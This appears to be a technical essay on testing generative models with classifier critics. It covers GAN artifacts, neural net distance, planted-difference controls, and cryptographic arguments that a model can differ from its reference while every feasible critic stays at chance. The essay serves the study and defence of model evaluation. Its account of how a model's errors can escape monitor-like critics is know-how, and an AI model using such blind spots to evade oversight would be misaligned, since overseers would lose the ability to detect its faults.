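Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried new classifiers on a set of GANs that generated pictures of bedrooms or faces. The GANs varied in size and had trained for between 1 and 200 passes through the data, so some produced much better pictures than others. They held back 10,000 examples for evaluating each GAN and applied three tests directly to the pixels. Two of the tests used classifiers (a small neural network and a nearest-neighbour method), and the third used a kernel.

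All the tests distinguished real pictures from generated ones almost perfectly, however good the pictures looked. The generated pictures contained a faint checkerboard pattern, which was enough to identify them. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traced such patterns to deconvolution, an operation that many generators use to turn a coarse image into a finer one. Enlarging the image by ordinary resizing and then applying a convolution removed the patterns.

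Each generator had trained against a discriminator that also worked on pixels, yet the checkerboard remained. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest that a discriminator may overfit to its generator's artefacts, which makes it a poor test of whether the two distributions match. A discriminator at chance at the end of training would therefore have been weak evidence that these GANs matched the real distribution.

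The fresh classifiers' success was not very informative either, because the checkerboard they detected has nothing to do with whether an image looks like a bedroom. Similarly, a critic could identify a chatbot's replies almost perfectly just because the chatbot always types curly apostrophes and the company's staff type straight ones. The critic's accuracy would be almost the same whether the chatbot gave the same advice as the staff or gave dangerous advice once in a hundred replies.

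Near-perfect accuracy also makes it impossible to rank models. Bischoff and colleagues fitted two simple models to images of the handwritten digit 1, and the samples from one looked clearly better. A critic distinguished both sets of samples from the real images with 100% accuracy.

### Lost diversity and poor optimisation

GANs often produce convincing images but leave out whole kinds of image in the reference, a failure called mode dropping. Bai, Ma and Risteski (2019) conjecture in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* that in practice this comes more from poor optimisation than from statistical limits.

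The statistical worry is that a weak discriminator can't detect the missing images, while a very powerful one needs an impractical amount of data. Bai and colleagues argue that a discriminator can avoid both problems if its design suits the generator, because it only has to detect the differences which that kind of generator can produce. They measure the true difference by the earth mover's distance W, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Let d be the neural net distance, the largest advantage that any critic in the class achieves. For generators that are invertible neural networks, they construct a class of discriminators with one extra layer and prove that, up to factors that depend on the networks,

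W² ≤ d ≤ W

If d is close to zero, so is W, and the generator can't have dropped many well-separated kinds of output. The amount of data needed also stays manageable. But d is the result for the best critic in the class, so unless training brought a critic close to that best one, its performing at chance doesn't show that d is small.

Bai and colleagues support the conjecture with experiments on artificial data, in which d tracked the true distance well. They also cite Lopez-Paz and Oquab to argue that a well-trained discriminator can often tell a GAN's outputs from real data, which suggests that the original training left d far from its minimum. The classifiers in that work succeeded because of checkerboard patterns. Their success suggests poor optimisation, but it is weak evidence about what caused the lost diversity. The theory also assumes that the generator can reproduce the reference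 exactly, which is doubtful for photographs. The conjecture is plausible but unproven. If it is right, training the critic for longer may reveal more than replacing it with a larger one.

### Features that hide a difference

To find out which GANs made natural-looking pictures, Lopez-Paz and Oquab switched from testing raw pixels to testing features from ResNet, a network already trained to recognise objects in photographs. The scores now separated good GANs from poor ones. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest using such scores to choose between models and to decide when to stop training, although they admit that the rankings are hard to evaluate objectively.

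The price of this change is that features can remove important differences along with irrelevant ones. For any function f that turns outputs into features,

TV(f(p), f(q)) ≤ TV(p, q)

where TV is the total variation distance. The chatbot from the first section answers 60% of questions and refuses 10%, while the reference answers 50% and refuses 20%. Suppose the critic's input only records whether a reply closed the conversation, which both answers and refusals do. The figure is then 70% for both sources, the distance falls from 0.10 to zero, and every possible critic is at chance.

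A different set of features can help in this case, but more data and larger critics can't. Bischoff and colleagues make the same point about networks like ResNet, which can turn different images into the same features.

Gavranović and Kerševan gave their classifier 18 measured quantities for each collision, the kind physicists use in the later analysis. A difference that doesn't affect any of those quantities would not affect an analysis based on them. Chatbot developers rarely have such a complete list of what matters.

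Features can also help a critic, because they leave it less to learn. If a critic performs at chance on raw text but better than chance on features computed from the same text, the raw text must contain the difference too. The critic trained on raw text was too weak, badly trained or short of data.

### Controls

Diefenbacher and colleagues recommend a quick check called a closure test. Let C(x) be the critic's estimate of the probability that output x came from the reference. The developer gives each model output the weight

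w(x) = C(x) / (1 − C(x))

For the best possible critic, this weight equals p(x)/q(x), so the weighted model outputs have the same frequencies as the reference. That critic gives the chatbot's refusals a probability of 0.67 and hence a weight of 2, which raises their share from 10% to the correct 20%. A critic that outputs one half for everything gives every reply a weight of 1 and leaves the share at 10%, so the developer can see that the critic has missed something. Diefenbacher and colleagues warn that the test is better at detecting a problem than at ruling one out, since the weighted outputs can match the reference on each measure separately and still differ in how the measures combine.

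A negative control compares the reference with itself. Gavranović and Kerševan split their simulated collisions in two and measured the distance between the halves to see how much distance chance alone produces. A critic's accuracy on a negative control should be about 50%. A clearly higher accuracy suggests a mistake, such as putting copies of the same reply in both the training and test sets.

Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2024), in *Refereeing the Referees*, use positive controls of graded size. They distort the reference by a known amount ε and find the smallest ε that a test detects at a given confidence level. They do this for artificial data with up to 100 dimensions and for simulated sprays of particles called jets. Where they know the exact distributions, they also run the most powerful test possible to show how much less sensitive the practical tests are.

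The same method works for a critic at chance. Instead of reporting only that the critic found nothing, the developer can report the smallest planted difference that it would have found. Such a result holds only for the kind of difference planted. A critic that detects insults may miss false medical advice, so the developer should plant several kinds. (Researchers test AI judges in a similar way, by inserting errors into answers.)

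### A worked protocol

Suppose a company has trained a support chatbot against a discriminator that is now at chance. The company most fears that the chatbot promises refunds which the rules forbid, something its staff never do. It could proceed as follows:

1. Freeze the chatbot and collect 10,000 of its replies. Collect 20,000 staff replies to the same mix of questions, none of them used in any earlier training, and divide them into groups A and B.
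2. Choose three sizes of critic. Give the smallest the same architecture as the old discriminator. Train a fresh critic for every comparison, using 16,000 replies for training and 4,000 for testing.
3. Compare group A with group B as a negative control.
4. Replace 5%, 10% and then 20% of group B with replies that promise a forbidden refund, and compare each version with group A.
5. Compare the chatbot with group A.
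6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with two other inputs: the text without formatting or punctuation, and a list of the actions in each reply, such as "refuses" or "promises a forbidden refund".

Pairing each of three critics with each of three inputs gives nine tests of the chatbot. At the usual 5% level, nine independent tests would have a 37% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% by nine for each test keeps that chance at or below 5%, but raises the accuracy needed for a detection from 51.3% to 52.0%.

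With invented figures, the results on the full text might be:

| Comparison with group A | Best possible critic | Small critic | Medium critic | Large critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B, nothing planted | 50% | 49.6% | 50.3% | 50.5% |
| Group B, 5% planted | 52.5% | 50.2% | 50.9% | 52.2% |
| Group B, 10% planted | 55% | 50.8% | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Group B, 20% planted | 60% | 53.1% | 57.4% | 59.0% |
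| Chatbot | unknown | 50.1% | 50.7% | 53.4% |

The small critic is newly trained and still at chance on the chatbot, so out-of-date parameters can't fully explain the old discriminator's result. The small critic also missed forbidden promises in one reply out of ten, so its 50.1% accuracy offers almost no reassurance. The large critic could tell the chatbot's replies from the reference replies. Allowing for sampling error, its true accuracy is probably at least 51.4%, which implies a total variation distance of at least 0.028.

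The company still doesn't know whether this difference matters. Suppose the large critic falls to 50.4% on the chatbot when formatting and punctuation are removed, but still detects promises planted in 5% of replies. Then most of what it found before was probably formatting and punctuation. If it also scores about 50% on the list of actions, and again detects the 5% control, the company has fairly good evidence that the chatbot makes forbidden promises in fewer than 5% of replies. Detecting promises in one reply out of a thousand would require a much larger test or a direct search.

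Even if all three critics had been at chance on every input, the planted promises would still have limited what the company could claim. It could report that its best critic detects forbidden promises at 5% and found nothing comparable in the chatbot. To make the same claim about rude replies or wrong delivery dates, it would have to plant those too.

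## Differences that a critic of limited size cannot see

Planting a known difference in the data can show that a critic is too weak to detect that kind of difference, but not how much a perfectly trained critic could miss. A network of limited size can represent only a limited set of rules for separating two distributions. Arora and colleagues worked out how different two distributions can be when all those rules fail.

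### Neural net distance

The neural net distance between two distributions is the largest advantage that any critic in a given class of neural networks achieves. If F is the class and D(x) is a critic's output, between 0 and 1, then

d(p, q) = max over D in F: | E_p[D(x)] − E_q[D(x)] |

Here E_p is the average over reference outputs and E_q the average over model outputs. If the critic outputs a probability, D(x) acts as the chance that it labels x "reference", so the difference is still an advantage.

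If F contained every possible function, the neural net distance would equal the total variation distance. A smaller class gives the same number or a lower one. If every critic in F can detect only requests for detail, the neural net distance for the support chatbot from the first section is zero, although the total variation distance is 0.10.

The neural net distance is practical because a developer can estimate it from samples. Arora and colleagues prove that for critics with N parameters, about N/ε² outputs from each source, up to constants and a logarithmic factor, are almost certainly enough to bring the largest advantage on those samples within ε of the largest advantage on an unlimited supply. The result holds throughout GAN training, even though the developer compares each new version of the generator with the same reference examples.

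### A fixed list of outputs

Arora and colleagues use the same theorem to show how large an unseen difference can be. Their example is a "model" that only picks outputs from a fixed random sample of about N/ε² reference outputs, again up to constants and logarithms. With high probability, no critic with N parameters has an advantage above ε against it.

A simpler version needs only two standard tools. Suppose there are K possible critics.

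1. Draw m outputs independently from the reference. The model picks from these m with equal probability.
2. Consider one critic. Its average output on the list is an average of m independent numbers between 0 and 1, and the expected value is the critic's average on the whole reference distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality, the two averages differ by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²).
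3. The probability that this happens for at least one of the K critics is at most the sum of the K separate probabilities, or 2K·e^(−2mε²). This step is called a union bound.
4. To keep that probability at or below η, it is enough that

m ≥ ln(2K/η) / (2ε²)

The number of critics, K, appears only inside a logarithm, so a fairly short list is enough even when K is extremely large. Arora and colleagues allow parameters to take any real value, which makes K infinite. They therefore choose a finite grid of critics so fine that every other critic behaves almost like one on the grid.

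The class is already finite on a computer. A critic with one million 16-bit parameters has 2^16,000,000 possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 11.1 million. For ε = 0.05, the formula divides this by 0.005, which gives about 2.2 billion. No such critic would therefore be more than 52.5% accurate against a model limited to a fixed list of 2.2 billion responses.

The choice of η hardly matters. The figure of 2.2 billion allows a 1% chance that the random list fails to fool every critic. Reducing this to one in a billion takes only about 3,200 more responses. Covering a thousand different architectures of the same size, instead of one, takes about 1,400 more. The critic's size and the permitted advantage matter far more:

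| Critic's parameters (16-bit) | List for advantage ≤ 0.10 | List for advantage ≤ 0.05 | List for advantage ≤ 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 555 million | 2.2 billion | 55 billion |
| 1 billion | 555 billion | 2.2 trillion | 55 trillion |

These lengths are sufficient, and much shorter lists may fool the critics that training actually produces. The theorem also doesn't say that a generator will end up with such a list. (In one simple experiment, *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) found that the variety of generated images grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off.)

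### How much variety the list leaves out

A list of 2.2 billion contains practically none of the roughly 10^470 possible 100-token answers, but the comparison exaggerates the loss because almost all of those answers are gibberish.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, offer a better measure, the branching factor, which is the effective number of tokens a language model chooses between at each step. Raising it to the power of 100 gives the effective number of 100-token answers to a prompt. They found that alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and human preferences, typically divides the branching factor by two to five. At the start of an answer, it sometimes fell from 12 to 1.2.

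If the branching factor averaged 2, there would be about 10^30 effective answers, and the list would leave out nearly all of them. If it averaged 1.2, there would be only about 83 million, fewer than the list contains. The number of effective answers equals the length of the list at a branching factor of about 1.24. A fixed list therefore leaves out far more of the effective answers to "write me a bedtime story" than to "what time do you close?"

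A chatbot that answers many different prompts could lose even more variety on each one. Suppose users send 2.3 billion different prompts equally often, and the chatbot has a single stored reply to each, drawn at random from what the staff might have written. Everyone who asked for a bedtime story in the same words would get the same story. But a critic sees only one prompt and its reply. The calculation is the same as before, with prompts in place of list entries, so no critic with a million 16-bit parameters would have an advantage above 0.05.

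A random list is in some ways a mild case. Every response on it comes from the reference, so none is worse than what the reference produces. A kind of reply that makes up one in a million of the reference's outputs would appear about 2,200 times among the 2.2 billion. Only extremely rare kinds, such as those that make up one in a hundred billion, would probably be missing. But a small neural net distance doesn't guarantee that the difference is this mild. In the example with requests for detail, the distance was zero, yet the chatbot refused too rarely.

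### Why more data does not help

Arora and colleagues point out that training the critic on more examples does not expose the list, because the limit comes from the critic's capacity. In the derivation above, Hoeffding's inequality compares the critic's average on the list with its exact average over the whole reference distribution, as if the critic had already seen unlimited data. Every setting of the critic's parameters has an advantage of at most 0.05, so even the best setting, which more training data can help the developer find, is nearly useless.

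It may help to compare the sizes of the critic and the list. At 100 tokens per response and two bytes per token, the list takes up about 440 gigabytes, while the critic's parameters take up 2 megabytes. The critic has nowhere to store which responses are on the list. A much larger critic could store more, but it would also need to see billions of the model's outputs to learn what to store. (The theorem covers only critics that judge one output at a time. A method that compares many outputs with each other could look for repeats.)

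Changing the design of the GAN doesn't necessarily help either. Some GANs also train an encoder, a network that works out which random numbers an image might have come from. Their critic sees the image and the numbers together, which researchers hoped would preserve variety. Arora, Risteski and Zhang (2017), in *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures*, prove that such a critic can be barely able to tell real pairs from generated ones even when the generator uses a limited set of images and the encoder extracts only noise. They add that training might still avoid these solutions in practice.

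### An equilibrium in which the critic guesses

GAN training is a game between two networks, and an equilibrium is a state in which neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. Some games, such as rock, paper, scissors, have an equilibrium only if the players randomise. Arora and colleagues prove that a GAN with a large enough generator has an approximate equilibrium, in which neither network can gain more than ε. In this equilibrium the generator "wins" and the critic outputs one half for every input.

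The proof builds the generator in three steps:

1. Imagine an unlimited collection of small generators, each of which produces almost the same output every time. Choosing among them at random, with the right frequencies, reproduces the reference. Against this mixture, a critic can do no better than output one half.
2. Draw a limited number of generators from the mixture, about N/ε² up to constants and logarithms. By the same counting argument as before, no critic with N parameters has an advantage above ε against this smaller mixture, which is essentially the fixed list again.
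3. Combine the chosen generators into a single network with one more layer. It uses part of its random input to select which generator's output to pass on.

The combined network needs roughly N²/ε² parameters. For a critic with a million parameters and ε = 0.05, that is about 400 trillion, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. A generator that large would be impractical for fooling such a small critic, but the proof only shows that this size is sufficient, and a much smaller network might work.

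The theorem assumes that a small generator can come close to producing any single output, but it assumes nothing about how complicated the reference is. Arora and colleagues offer the theorem to explain why generators so often win in practice. A critic may therefore output one half only because its size is limited.

Training may not reach an equilibrium even when one exists. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a game in which one player chooses x to make the product xy small and the other chooses y to make it large. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. If both players repeatedly take small steps in the direction that helps them, they circle the equilibrium and move slightly further from it with each step.

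### The trouble with unlimited critics

Removing the size limit may help a critic detect the lost variety that limited critics miss, but it also lets the critic separate two samples from the same distribution. If the samples have no reply in common, the critic can memorise both and tell them apart without error.

Arora and colleagues prove a similar result for the earth mover's distance. They take a normal distribution in many dimensions, scaled so that a typical point lies about 1 unit from the centre. Two samples from it are almost certainly at least 1.1 apart unless they are exponentially large in the number of dimensions. A model that has memorised one sample is also more than 1 unit from the true distribution. A perfect model and a memorising one would therefore both look far away if a developer measured them against fresh samples.

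A separate test set prevents false alarms caused by memorisation, but a critic that has only memorised its training examples will score at chance on that set whether or not the distributions match.

This is the dilemma that Bai and colleagues set out to escape. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, give recent estimates of how much data it takes to get past it. They measure a generator's error by the largest difference in the average of any sufficiently smooth function. They then divide the error into four parts:

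- how well the critics can imitate those smooth functions
- how well the generator can fit the reference examples
- sampling error from the limited number of reference examples
- sampling error from the limited number of random inputs to the generator

With well-chosen network sizes and n reference examples, the total error shrinks in proportion to n^(−β/d), where d is the number of dimensions and β measures the smoothness of the functions. This rate applies when d is more than twice β, and no other method can improve on it in general. With β = 1, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many examples in 10 dimensions and about 10^30 times as many in 100 dimensions.

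Data are easier to learn when the examples lie close to a surface with few dimensions, because that smaller number replaces d in the formula. Jiao and colleagues also show that a critic can have very many parameters without overfitting if training keeps its weights small enough, so parameter count is only a rough measure of capacity. Their guarantees assume that training finds the best generator against the best critic, and any shortfall adds to the error.

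### The discrimination–generalisation trade-off

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs*, study the same tension by asking how large the critic class should be. It should be large enough that the neural net distance is zero only when the distributions are identical, but small enough that results on a sample hold for new outputs.

The first requirement is easy to meet. A critic with a single neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies one simple function to the result. Zhang and colleagues prove that if every possible single-neuron critic has the same average output on two distributions, the distributions are identical. This is because weighted sums of single neurons can approximate any continuous function, so if every neuron has the same average on both distributions, every continuous function does too.

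This is compatible with the fixed list because the proof requires the averages to be exactly equal. A finite test can only show that they are close, so the guarantee depends on how many neurons it takes to represent the difference. Suppose no single neuron's average differs by more than 0.01 between the two sources. If the behaviour that matters is a weighted sum of neurons, and the absolute values of the weights add up to 20, its average can differ by up to 0.20. If they add up to 500, the bound is 5, which is useless for a frequency that must lie between 0 and 1.

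Larger critics help because they represent complicated behaviours more directly, with smaller total weights. For small critics, the guarantee weakens quickly as the dimension rises. Zhang and colleagues bound a standard distance between distributions, which here runs from 0 to 2, by a power of the largest single-neuron difference. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a difference of 0.01 gives a bound of about 0.1 in one dimension, 0.5 in ten and 0.9 in a hundred.

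The second requirement favours small critics. Zhang and colleagues measure the size of a class by how well its critics can fit random labels. If the critics fit them badly, a generator that scores well on the training sample will also score well on new data, however large the generator is. But the same small critics score the new data, and the guarantee is easy to obtain partly because their test is easy to pass, which makes it less reassuring than it sounds.

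### Critics designed for a particular generator

Bai and colleagues answer the dilemma from the previous section with a critic class designed for the generator. They say that such a class has restricted approximability if a small neural net distance guarantees a small earth mover's distance for every distribution the generator can produce.

For normal distributions, single-neuron critics are enough. For generators that are invertible neural networks, Bai and colleagues prove the inequality given in the previous section. The proof uses the log-ratio, log p(x) − log q(x), which is positive where the reference is more likely to produce x and negative where the model is. An invertible network turns each set of random numbers into a different output, so we can run it backwards and calculate the probability density of any output. Another network, with up to two more layers than the generator, can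 therefore compute the log-ratio. Because this network belongs to the critic class, a small neural net distance means the average log-ratio is nearly the same under both distributions. Bai and colleagues show that the earth mover's distance is then small too.

An invertible generator can't produce the fixed list, so the list is not a counterexample. The generator's outputs spread over the whole space, and limits on its weights prevent them from concentrating around a few points.

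The guarantee has five main conditions:

1. Some generator in the class can reproduce the reference exactly.
2. The generators are invertible and their weights stay within fixed limits. (A second theorem allows outputs that lie on a lower-dimensional surface, but still requires different random inputs to give different outputs.)
3. The critic class contains the log-ratio for every pair of generators, or a close approximation to it.
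4. Training finds the best critic in the class, or nearly the best.
5. The sample is large enough. In their bound for invertible networks, doubling the number of dimensions multiplies the required sample by about 16.

### Whether a language model could meet the conditions

A language model isn't invertible in this sense, since many different random draws can produce the same sentence. However, invertibility mainly made the probabilities computable, and an ordinary language model computes the probability of any text directly. We can therefore compute the log-ratio of the probabilities that two language models assign to a text.

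Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, built a critic for image generators in this way. They froze a trained generator, which gives an image x the probability q(x), and made a trainable copy, which gives it r(x). The critic's output is

D(x) = r(x) / (r(x) + q(x))

This is the formula for the optimal discriminator, with the copy in place of the unknown reference. At the start r equals q, so the critic outputs one half for every input, however good or bad the generator is. Training then raises r on real images and lowers it on generated ones. The copy also becomes a better generator. On one set of small photographs, its Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) fell from 1.79 to 1.30, which suggests the critic had found differences left over from ordinary training. *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation* (2026) applies the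 same kind of critic to text.

Zheng and colleagues prove that the copy ends up matching the reference exactly, but only if the copy has unlimited capacity. They also prove that a nearly optimal training score implies a small difference between the two, provided the log-ratios stay within fixed limits. This is hard to guarantee for text, because a person may write something to which the model gives almost no probability. Large log-ratios also take more data to average reliably. In Arora and colleagues' theorem, a tenfold increase in the range of the critic's scores requires a hundredfold increase in sample size.

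The conditions are easiest to meet when the reference is another language model whose probabilities are available. In that case the developer doesn't need a learned critic. The average of log p(x) − log q(x) over reference outputs is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the total variation distance is at most the square root of half this number. A divergence of 0.005 per reply would limit the distance to 0.05, an upper bound that no critic's accuracy can provide. But differences add up over a reply. At 0.01 per token, a 100-token reply has a divergence of 1, which gives an uninformative limit of 0.71. The developer also has to estimate the average from a sample, which may miss rare replies with very large log-ratios.

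When the reference is human writing, nobody can calculate p(x), confirm that any language model could reproduce it exactly, or confirm that training has found the best critic. The developer could still approximate the result's conditions by using a critic about as large as the model it judges and built in a similar way. This would make an undetected difference less likely but would not rule one out.

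The limits on the generator may be the hardest condition to meet. A large language model can memorise a lot of text, so a critic designed for it would have to detect fixed lists among many other things. Bai and colleagues explain that some limits are necessary because an unrestricted network could probably compute pseudorandom functions, whose outputs no efficient algorithm can distinguish from truly random ones.

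## Indistinguishable to every feasible critic

The fixed list in Arora and colleagues' theorem fools only critics that are small compared with the list, so a larger critic could detect it. But work in cryptography since the 1980s suggests that two distributions could have almost no outputs in common even if every critic that anyone could realistically build did no better than chance at telling them apart. Cryptographers study this situation because an encrypted message is secure only if nobody with a realistic computer can tell it from random symbols.

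### Computational indistinguishability

Two sources are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient algorithm has only a negligible advantage in telling them apart. The definition uses a size n, such as the length of an encryption key. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰. An advantage is negligible if, for every c, it eventually falls below 1/n^c as n grows, as 2^(−n) does. Total variation distance allows algorithms unlimited running time, so it can be close to 1 for two sources that are computationally indistinguishable.

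The standard example is a pseudorandom generator. This is a program that stretches a short string of random bits, called the seed, into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random bits.

A simple construction using a parity bit fools some critics, but not every feasible one. Suppose the reference is four uniformly random bits, while the model outputs three random bits and a fourth that makes the number of ones even. The model can then produce only half of the 16 four-bit strings: 0000, 0011, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010, 1100 and 1111. A critic that sees any three of the four bits does no better than chance, because all eight combinations of those three are equally likely under both distributions. A critic that sees all four can count the ones and label every string with an odd count "reference". Its advantage is 0.5, which equals the total variation distance between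 the two distributions.

A good generator omits most strings too, since a seed of m bits can produce at most 2^m outputs. But the pattern in its outputs has to be too hard for any efficient algorithm to find. The computer scientist Oded Goldreich proposed a candidate that works like this:

1. For each output bit, choose five positions in the seed at random. These choices are public and never change.
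2. Look up the seed bits x₁ to x₅ in those positions. The output bit is x₁ XOR x₂ XOR x₃ XOR (x₄ AND x₅).

XOR gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, and AND gives 1 if both of its inputs are. If the five bits are 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, the first three give 0 and the last two give 1, so the output bit is 1.

Without the AND, a generator that stretched 50 bits to 200 would have at least 150 independent patterns like the one in the four-bit example, and a critic could find them with ordinary linear algebra.

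Nobody has proved that Goldreich's generator is secure, although researchers have proved that several broad families of attack fail. Trying every seed always works in principle, but for a 128-bit seed it would take about 10^22 years at a billion seeds per second.

### Simple generators that no feasible critic detects

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to neural networks in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*. They assumed that secure local pseudorandom generators exist. In a local generator, each output bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits, such as five, so a very small network can compute it.

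They measure the difference between distributions by the Wasserstein distance, which is another name for the earth mover's distance. An equivalent definition makes it look like a critic's advantage:

W(p, q) = max over f: E_p[f(x)] − E_q[f(x)]

Here f can be any function whose value changes by at most the distance x moves. This limits how steep f can be, but not its size or how long it takes to compute.

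The theorem concerns reference distributions that a network with a fixed number of layers can produce from random numbers. The reference must also be "diverse", which means that no set of 2^m points comes close to matching it. Chen and colleagues prove that another simple network then exists whose outputs stay at least a constant Wasserstein distance from the reference, yet no network of polynomial size (with a similar limit on its slope) has more than a negligible advantage against it. The proof runs roughly as follows:

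1. Let H be the network that turns random numbers into reference outputs.
2. Build a new generator by feeding H numbers made from pseudorandom bits instead.
3. Suppose some polynomial-size critic could tell the new generator's outputs from the reference. Running H and then the critic would tell pseudorandom bits from random ones, which contradicts the assumption.
4. A seed of m bits gives the new generator at most 2^m different outputs. Because the reference is diverse, the two distributions are far apart.

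A further step replaces the seed bits with continuous random numbers, which GANs normally use.

Unlike in Arora and colleagues' theorem, the critic here can be far larger than the generator and still fail. The generator's capacity isn't the problem either, since a network of similar size could reproduce the reference perfectly. (Bai and colleagues' guarantee still holds, because it covers only invertible generators with limited weights.)

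### Fifty bits stretched to two hundred

Chen and colleagues also tested Goldreich's generator against real discriminators. The generator stretched 50 random bits to 200, and the reference was 200 truly random bits. The generator can produce at most 2^50 of the 2^200 possible strings, so the total variation distance between its output and the reference is within 10^(−45) of 1. By a counting argument, at least 99.8% of random strings differ from every string the generator can produce in more than 40 of their 200 bits.

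Four trained discriminators, with one, two, three and four hidden layers of 200 units each, all scored worse on fresh data than a critic that always outputs one half.

This is weaker evidence for the theorem than it may seem. At a billion seeds per second, a computer could try every 50-bit seed in 13 days, so a feasible critic exists and training didn't find it. The experiment also had no positive control, so the same discriminators might have missed even the version without the AND, which is easy to break. Chen and colleagues acknowledge they can't guarantee their discriminators were the best possible. The experiment better illustrates a practical problem, which is that four critics of different depths can all perform at chance even when the two distributions barely overlap.

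### Why nobody can prove that a generator fools them

The theorem depends on an unproven assumption, and Chen and colleagues show why removing it would be hard. Suppose someone described a generator that stretches m bits to a multiple of m log m, and proved without assumptions that no network with a fixed number of layers, and only slightly more units than output bits, could detect it. That proof would also establish that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a long-standing conjecture about circuits.

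TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of threshold gates can solve. A threshold gate adds up its weighted inputs and compares the sum with a cut-off, much like a neuron. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve if the number of layers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. The conjecture is that some problems in NC¹ are not in TC⁰.

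A small circuit that could usually determine whether any seed produces a given string would be an excellent critic. Proving that no small circuit is a good critic therefore requires proving that no small circuit can usually make that distinction, and complexity theorists have made little progress on such proofs.

Known lower bounds are weak. According to *TC0 wires*, a page on open problems, a threshold circuit with d layers needs about n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires, with c ≈ 2.41, to compute whether the number of ones in an n-bit input is odd. For a million input bits and five layers, that is only about 1.2 million wires, ignoring constants. Proving a bound of the same form for every c above 1, for one of the hardest problems in NC¹, would settle the conjecture.

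### Whether the mathematics of 2026 changes this

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of setting true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a faster method. Finding the seed of a local generator is a similar problem, because each output bit is a condition on a few seed bits.

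OpenAI's algorithm does not refute the assumption about local generators, which rules out only polynomial-time attacks. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, puts the algorithm's running time at roughly exp(n/√log n), which grows faster than any power of n. The algorithm is also no threat in practice, since Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

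In November, Anthropic and OpenAI also both proved that VP ≠ VNP, a version of the P ≠ NP conjecture for circuits that add and multiply. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, expects the method to avoid one of the main obstacles to proofs about circuits. This makes a breakthrough on threshold circuits more plausible, but the result doesn't cover them.

OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication includes a lower bound for checking whether all the entries in a list are different. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) extends the bound to ordinary Boolean circuits. But the bound can't separate TC⁰ from NC¹, because a circuit with a few layers can solve this problem by comparing every pair of entries at once. *TC0 wires* listed the conjecture as open in August, and none of these later results settles it.

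P ≠ NP also remained unproved in late November, when Aaronson put his confidence in it at 96%. If P equalled NP, an efficient critic could always check whether a seed exists, so no pseudorandom generator would be secure. A proof that P ≠ NP would rule this out but would not show that local generators are secure. Aaronson reported in October that AI companies had begun testing whether their internal models could break cryptographic systems. A successful attack on all local generators would remove the basis of Chen and colleagues' theorem.

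### Good enough for every efficient user

Chen and colleagues respond to their own theorem by suggesting that closeness in Wasserstein distance may be too strict a requirement. If no polynomial-time algorithm can tell a model's outputs from the reference, the outputs should be good enough for people and for any later application, since both are presumably limited to polynomial time too.

Suppose a shop's software reads support replies and opens a refund case after 3% of staff replies and 5% of chatbot replies. The software is then a critic with an advantage of 0.02. If no efficient critic has an advantage above 0.001, no efficient software can behave this differently on the two sources. Someone who reads 100 independent replies can have an advantage of at most 100 times 0.001, or 0.1. The LessWrong argument about replacing people with machine copies has the same structure, with the rest of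 the world as the critic.

A large total variation distance isn't harmful in itself, as an example from ordinary software shows. Suppose a chatbot's program starts each reply with a fresh 64-bit seed for its random choices. It can then give at most 1.8 × 10^19 different replies to "write me a bedtime story", while truly random choices would give about 10^30 effective answers if the branching factor is 2. The total variation distance between the two distributions is close to 1, yet the stories are no worse.

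### Outcome indistinguishability

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, develop a similar standard for predictions. Suppose a program estimates each patient's chance of surviving for five years. For each patient, draw an artificial outcome using the program's probability. The program meets the standard, for a class of critics and a tolerance ε, if every critic A in the class satisfies

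| Pr[A(patient, real outcome) = 1] − Pr[A(patient, artificial outcome) = 1] | ≤ ε

Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient algorithm can tell which from their records. A program that gives everyone a 50% chance of survival meets the standard, even though it is off by 50 percentage points for every patient. Dwork and colleagues regard this as the best understanding that is computationally feasible, which seems right for a doctor who has only those records.

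They also show how to build such a predictor. The procedure starts with any predictor, looks for a critic whose advantage exceeds ε, adjusts the predictor to correct what that critic found, and repeats. Each correction brings the predictor closer to the truth by at least a minimum amount, so the procedure must end. It resembles GAN training, except that it stops only when no critic in the class has an advantage above ε. If the critics are circuits of size s, the final predictor needs a size of about s/ε², however complicated the real world is. With ε = 0.05, it is about 400 times as large as a critic, ignoring constants.

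Dwork and colleagues accept that this has a worrying side, since it means that a developer can train an incorrect model whose errors no efficient inspection will detect. How much an inspection can detect depends on what the inspectors have. Their example is a medical board with one of four levels of access:

1. patients' files and outcomes, real or artificial
2. the program's probability for each of those patients as well
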